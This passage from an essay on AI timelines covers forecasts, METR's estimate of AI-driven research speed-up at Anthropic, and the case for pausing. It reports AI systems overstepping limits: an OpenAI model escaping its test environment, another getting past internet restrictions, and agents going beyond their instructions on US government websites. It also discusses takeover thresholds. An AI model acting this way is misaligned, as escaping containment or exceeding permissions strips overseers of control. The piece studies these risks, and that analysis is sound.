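| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, and a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | METR's estimate of research speed-up at Anthropic |

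In December, the model's own estimates were a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43 percent chance that it would within three. Lifland raised both figures because the model left out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. He still saw a 40 percent chance that it would take longer than the three years that critics of *The Problem* discussed. Like Davidson and Houlden, the project admitted that many of its inputs were intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when it would start.

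The project also compared events with its *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, their preliminary figure was 75 percent.

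In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. The forecasts for automated coders and top-expert-dominating AI both moved about a year and a half earlier. The window therefore seemed likely to open sooner, but the expected time between the two milestones hardly changed.

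By August the project preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because no time horizon clearly marks the point at which programmers become unnecessary (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo guessed that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of about 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The update also allowed for the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast.

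### How much faster research has become

The November forecasts rest mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

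The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

If AI really has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument goes like this:

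1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't speed up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, or four to nine times.
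3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. By now, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal polls. A tenfold increase in this sense means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues. Cotra thinks that simply extrapolating the trend would give superintelligence within a year. She also reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated research, although the company wrote in its stock-market filing only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

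In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's findings that AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. The team then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027, and the slowest of the simpler methods gave mid-2028. Extending the recent pace with no further acceleration gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the team allowed for uncertainty in its inputs. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

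*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) largely endorses METR's findings but doubts what people infer from them. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of faster progress, but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone might speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

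Tadepalli also finds the staff's estimates hard to believe. If AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times and an overall acceleration of only 10 to 12 percent. These figures are probably too low, because the comparison leaves out the speed-up that GPT-5.2 already provided.

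The point about experiments is more important, but it bears more on future progress than on today's speed. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI crosses the same range of capability in half the time, whether the cause is better AI labour or more chips. But better AI labour can help produce further improvements in AI labour, while a company that relies on more chips has to keep buying them. The more of the speed-up that came from chips, the less reason there is to expect another doubling soon.

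Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence against runaway acceleration. Tadepalli notes that its Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders, although many people had assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had better internal models to help with their research. A small lead in automated research is therefore less likely to already decide which company wins. The recovery doesn't show that progress is slow, because all three companies could be speeding up together.

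Even people who find the November forecasts too aggressive take them seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also warns against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027, because a small change in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates by a lot.

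### The milestones are only proxies

None of these milestones marks the start or end of the middle regime. The window has probably already opened for some safety work, even without an automated coder. Its end is harder to place. If Karnofsky is right about large numbers of human-level copies, AIs might be able to take over before any one of them matches top experts at everything. But the window might last until well after one does if people secure their computers and limit what AIs can do.

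A superhuman AI researcher is the most relevant milestone, because Greenblatt's estimates of danger rise steeply as AI automates research. But an AI could be the world's best AI researcher and still be poor at running factories or judging how a government will react. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and don't settle whether other abilities would quickly follow. Progress in other fields might need data that companies can collect only slowly. People could then have years with AIs that are superhuman at research but lack some skill a takeover requires.

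Mowshowitz distinguishes capability milestones from the *point of no return*, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and from a visible takeover, which might come later. The point of no return is more relevant here, but much harder to observe. Mowshowitz thinks it could realistically come in 2027, though he considers this unlikely. He also reports a more alarming warning from Paul Christiano that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano has long argued that people can learn a great deal about alignment from weaker AI, but he now wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Even someone optimistic about learning in the window may therefore think it is closing too fast.

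### When to use a limited delay

Carlsmith's case for slowing down inside the sweet spot depends on how much AI labour adds to safety work. Suppose, as an invented example, that people can pause for a total of six months. Before the usefulness threshold, human researchers do 1 unit of safety work a month, so the pause gives 6 units. In the sweet spot, AIs help them do 5 units a month, so the same pause gives 30. After the takeover threshold, researchers might get even more done with AI help, but they would be relying on AIs that could disempower them.

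This treats the six months as a fixed supply. But Carlsmith acknowledges that early pauses might make later ones easier. Companies could learn how to stop training safely, and governments could test whether they can detect cheating. In the example, moving one month of the pause earlier loses 4 units of work. The move makes up for this loss if the practice makes the later pause at least 24 days longer than it would have been.

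A late pause might also never happen. If people pause early, they are sure of 6 units, while a plan to pause later is worth 30 units multiplied by the chance that they carry it out. The late plan is better only if that chance is above 20 percent. People could easily fail to carry it out, because by then companies may be earning enormous sums from their AIs and be afraid of falling behind, and nobody may be sure where the takeover threshold is.

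Early pauses also have drawbacks. If nothing bad happens, the public may conclude that the fear was exaggerated. Chip factories would keep working, so progress might be faster when training resumed, and a six-month pause would delay progress by less than six months. But this dispute matters less than it did a few years ago. If AI already makes researchers several times more productive, a pause now would provide both practice and at least some of the AI help that Carlsmith wants to wait for.

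### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show what one company has been willing to do. TIME reported the first on 18 August. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios reported that the pause was to last two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning.

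The second pause ended on 1 October, but accounts of its start differ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 20 September, the day the model in training got past the company's internet restrictions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the decision on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models, which made it broader than the August pause.

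OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Requiring this documentation is better than stopping for a set number of days, because it ties the restart to evidence. But OpenAI described its guidelines as initial and full safety cases as an aspiration, and it ended the pause three days after publishing the paper.

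The same day, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Delaying a release keeps a risky model away from the public but doesn't by itself slow the development of the next one.

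The pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice, which some people had doubted. But both came after something had gone wrong, and together they lasted about 25 days at most. A company working at twice its old pace would be back on its old trend 25 days later. OpenAI also decided alone when to stop and when to restart.

OpenAI's rivals had no obligation to pause with it. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, but that agreement might be difficult. The head of Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. Yet METR's study of Anthropic, which covered the weeks of both OpenAI pauses, found progress at about double the earlier rate. When several companies are close to the frontier,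 a pause by one mostly changes which is ahead.

### A longer slowdown

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in frontier development, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. The AI Futures Project proposed such an agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published before its August forecasts. The proposed slowdown is much longer than any that a single company has tried.

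The project wants the slowdown to begin before anyone trains a superhuman AI researcher. It thinks that companies are not on track to align one, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. It expects that China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the model itself. A pause that began after such a theft would have to bind whoever had the stolen method or model. This is a strong reason not to save the whole delay for the last moment, even if AI labour would be most productive then.

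A lasting slowdown can gain more time than a pause. In the example at the start of this section, progress quadruples to 8 points a month once AI reaches 70 points, and AI crosses the last 15 points in less than two months. If an agreement held progress to half a point a month from that point, those 15 points would take 30 months and the whole window would last nearly three years. Safety researchers would have highly capable AIs for most of that time, and governments would have time to pass laws and build defences.

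To achieve this, an agreement would have to restrict how companies use the chips they already have, as well as limit the growth of computing power. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, a company whose hardware stopped growing but whose software improved eight times faster would still progress overall at four times the recent pace. If the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* are right that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by 40 percent, and further cuts had the same proportional effect, halving their speed would take a cut of about 96 percent. Cuts would slow research more once AIs did most of it, because the AIs would run on the chips.

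Inspectors would therefore need to know what a data centre was doing as well as how many chips it held. They would have to tell a forbidden experiment from permitted safety research, which may use the same models and much of the same code. A company could also label its capability research as safety research. Rules that allowed only approved projects on large clusters would make such mislabelling harder, but would also slow some useful work.

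The political prospects looked mixed in late 2026. Condon reports that in September President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. A government that thinks it is ahead has little reason to accept limits on its own companies unless it is more afraid of what they are building than of losing the lead.
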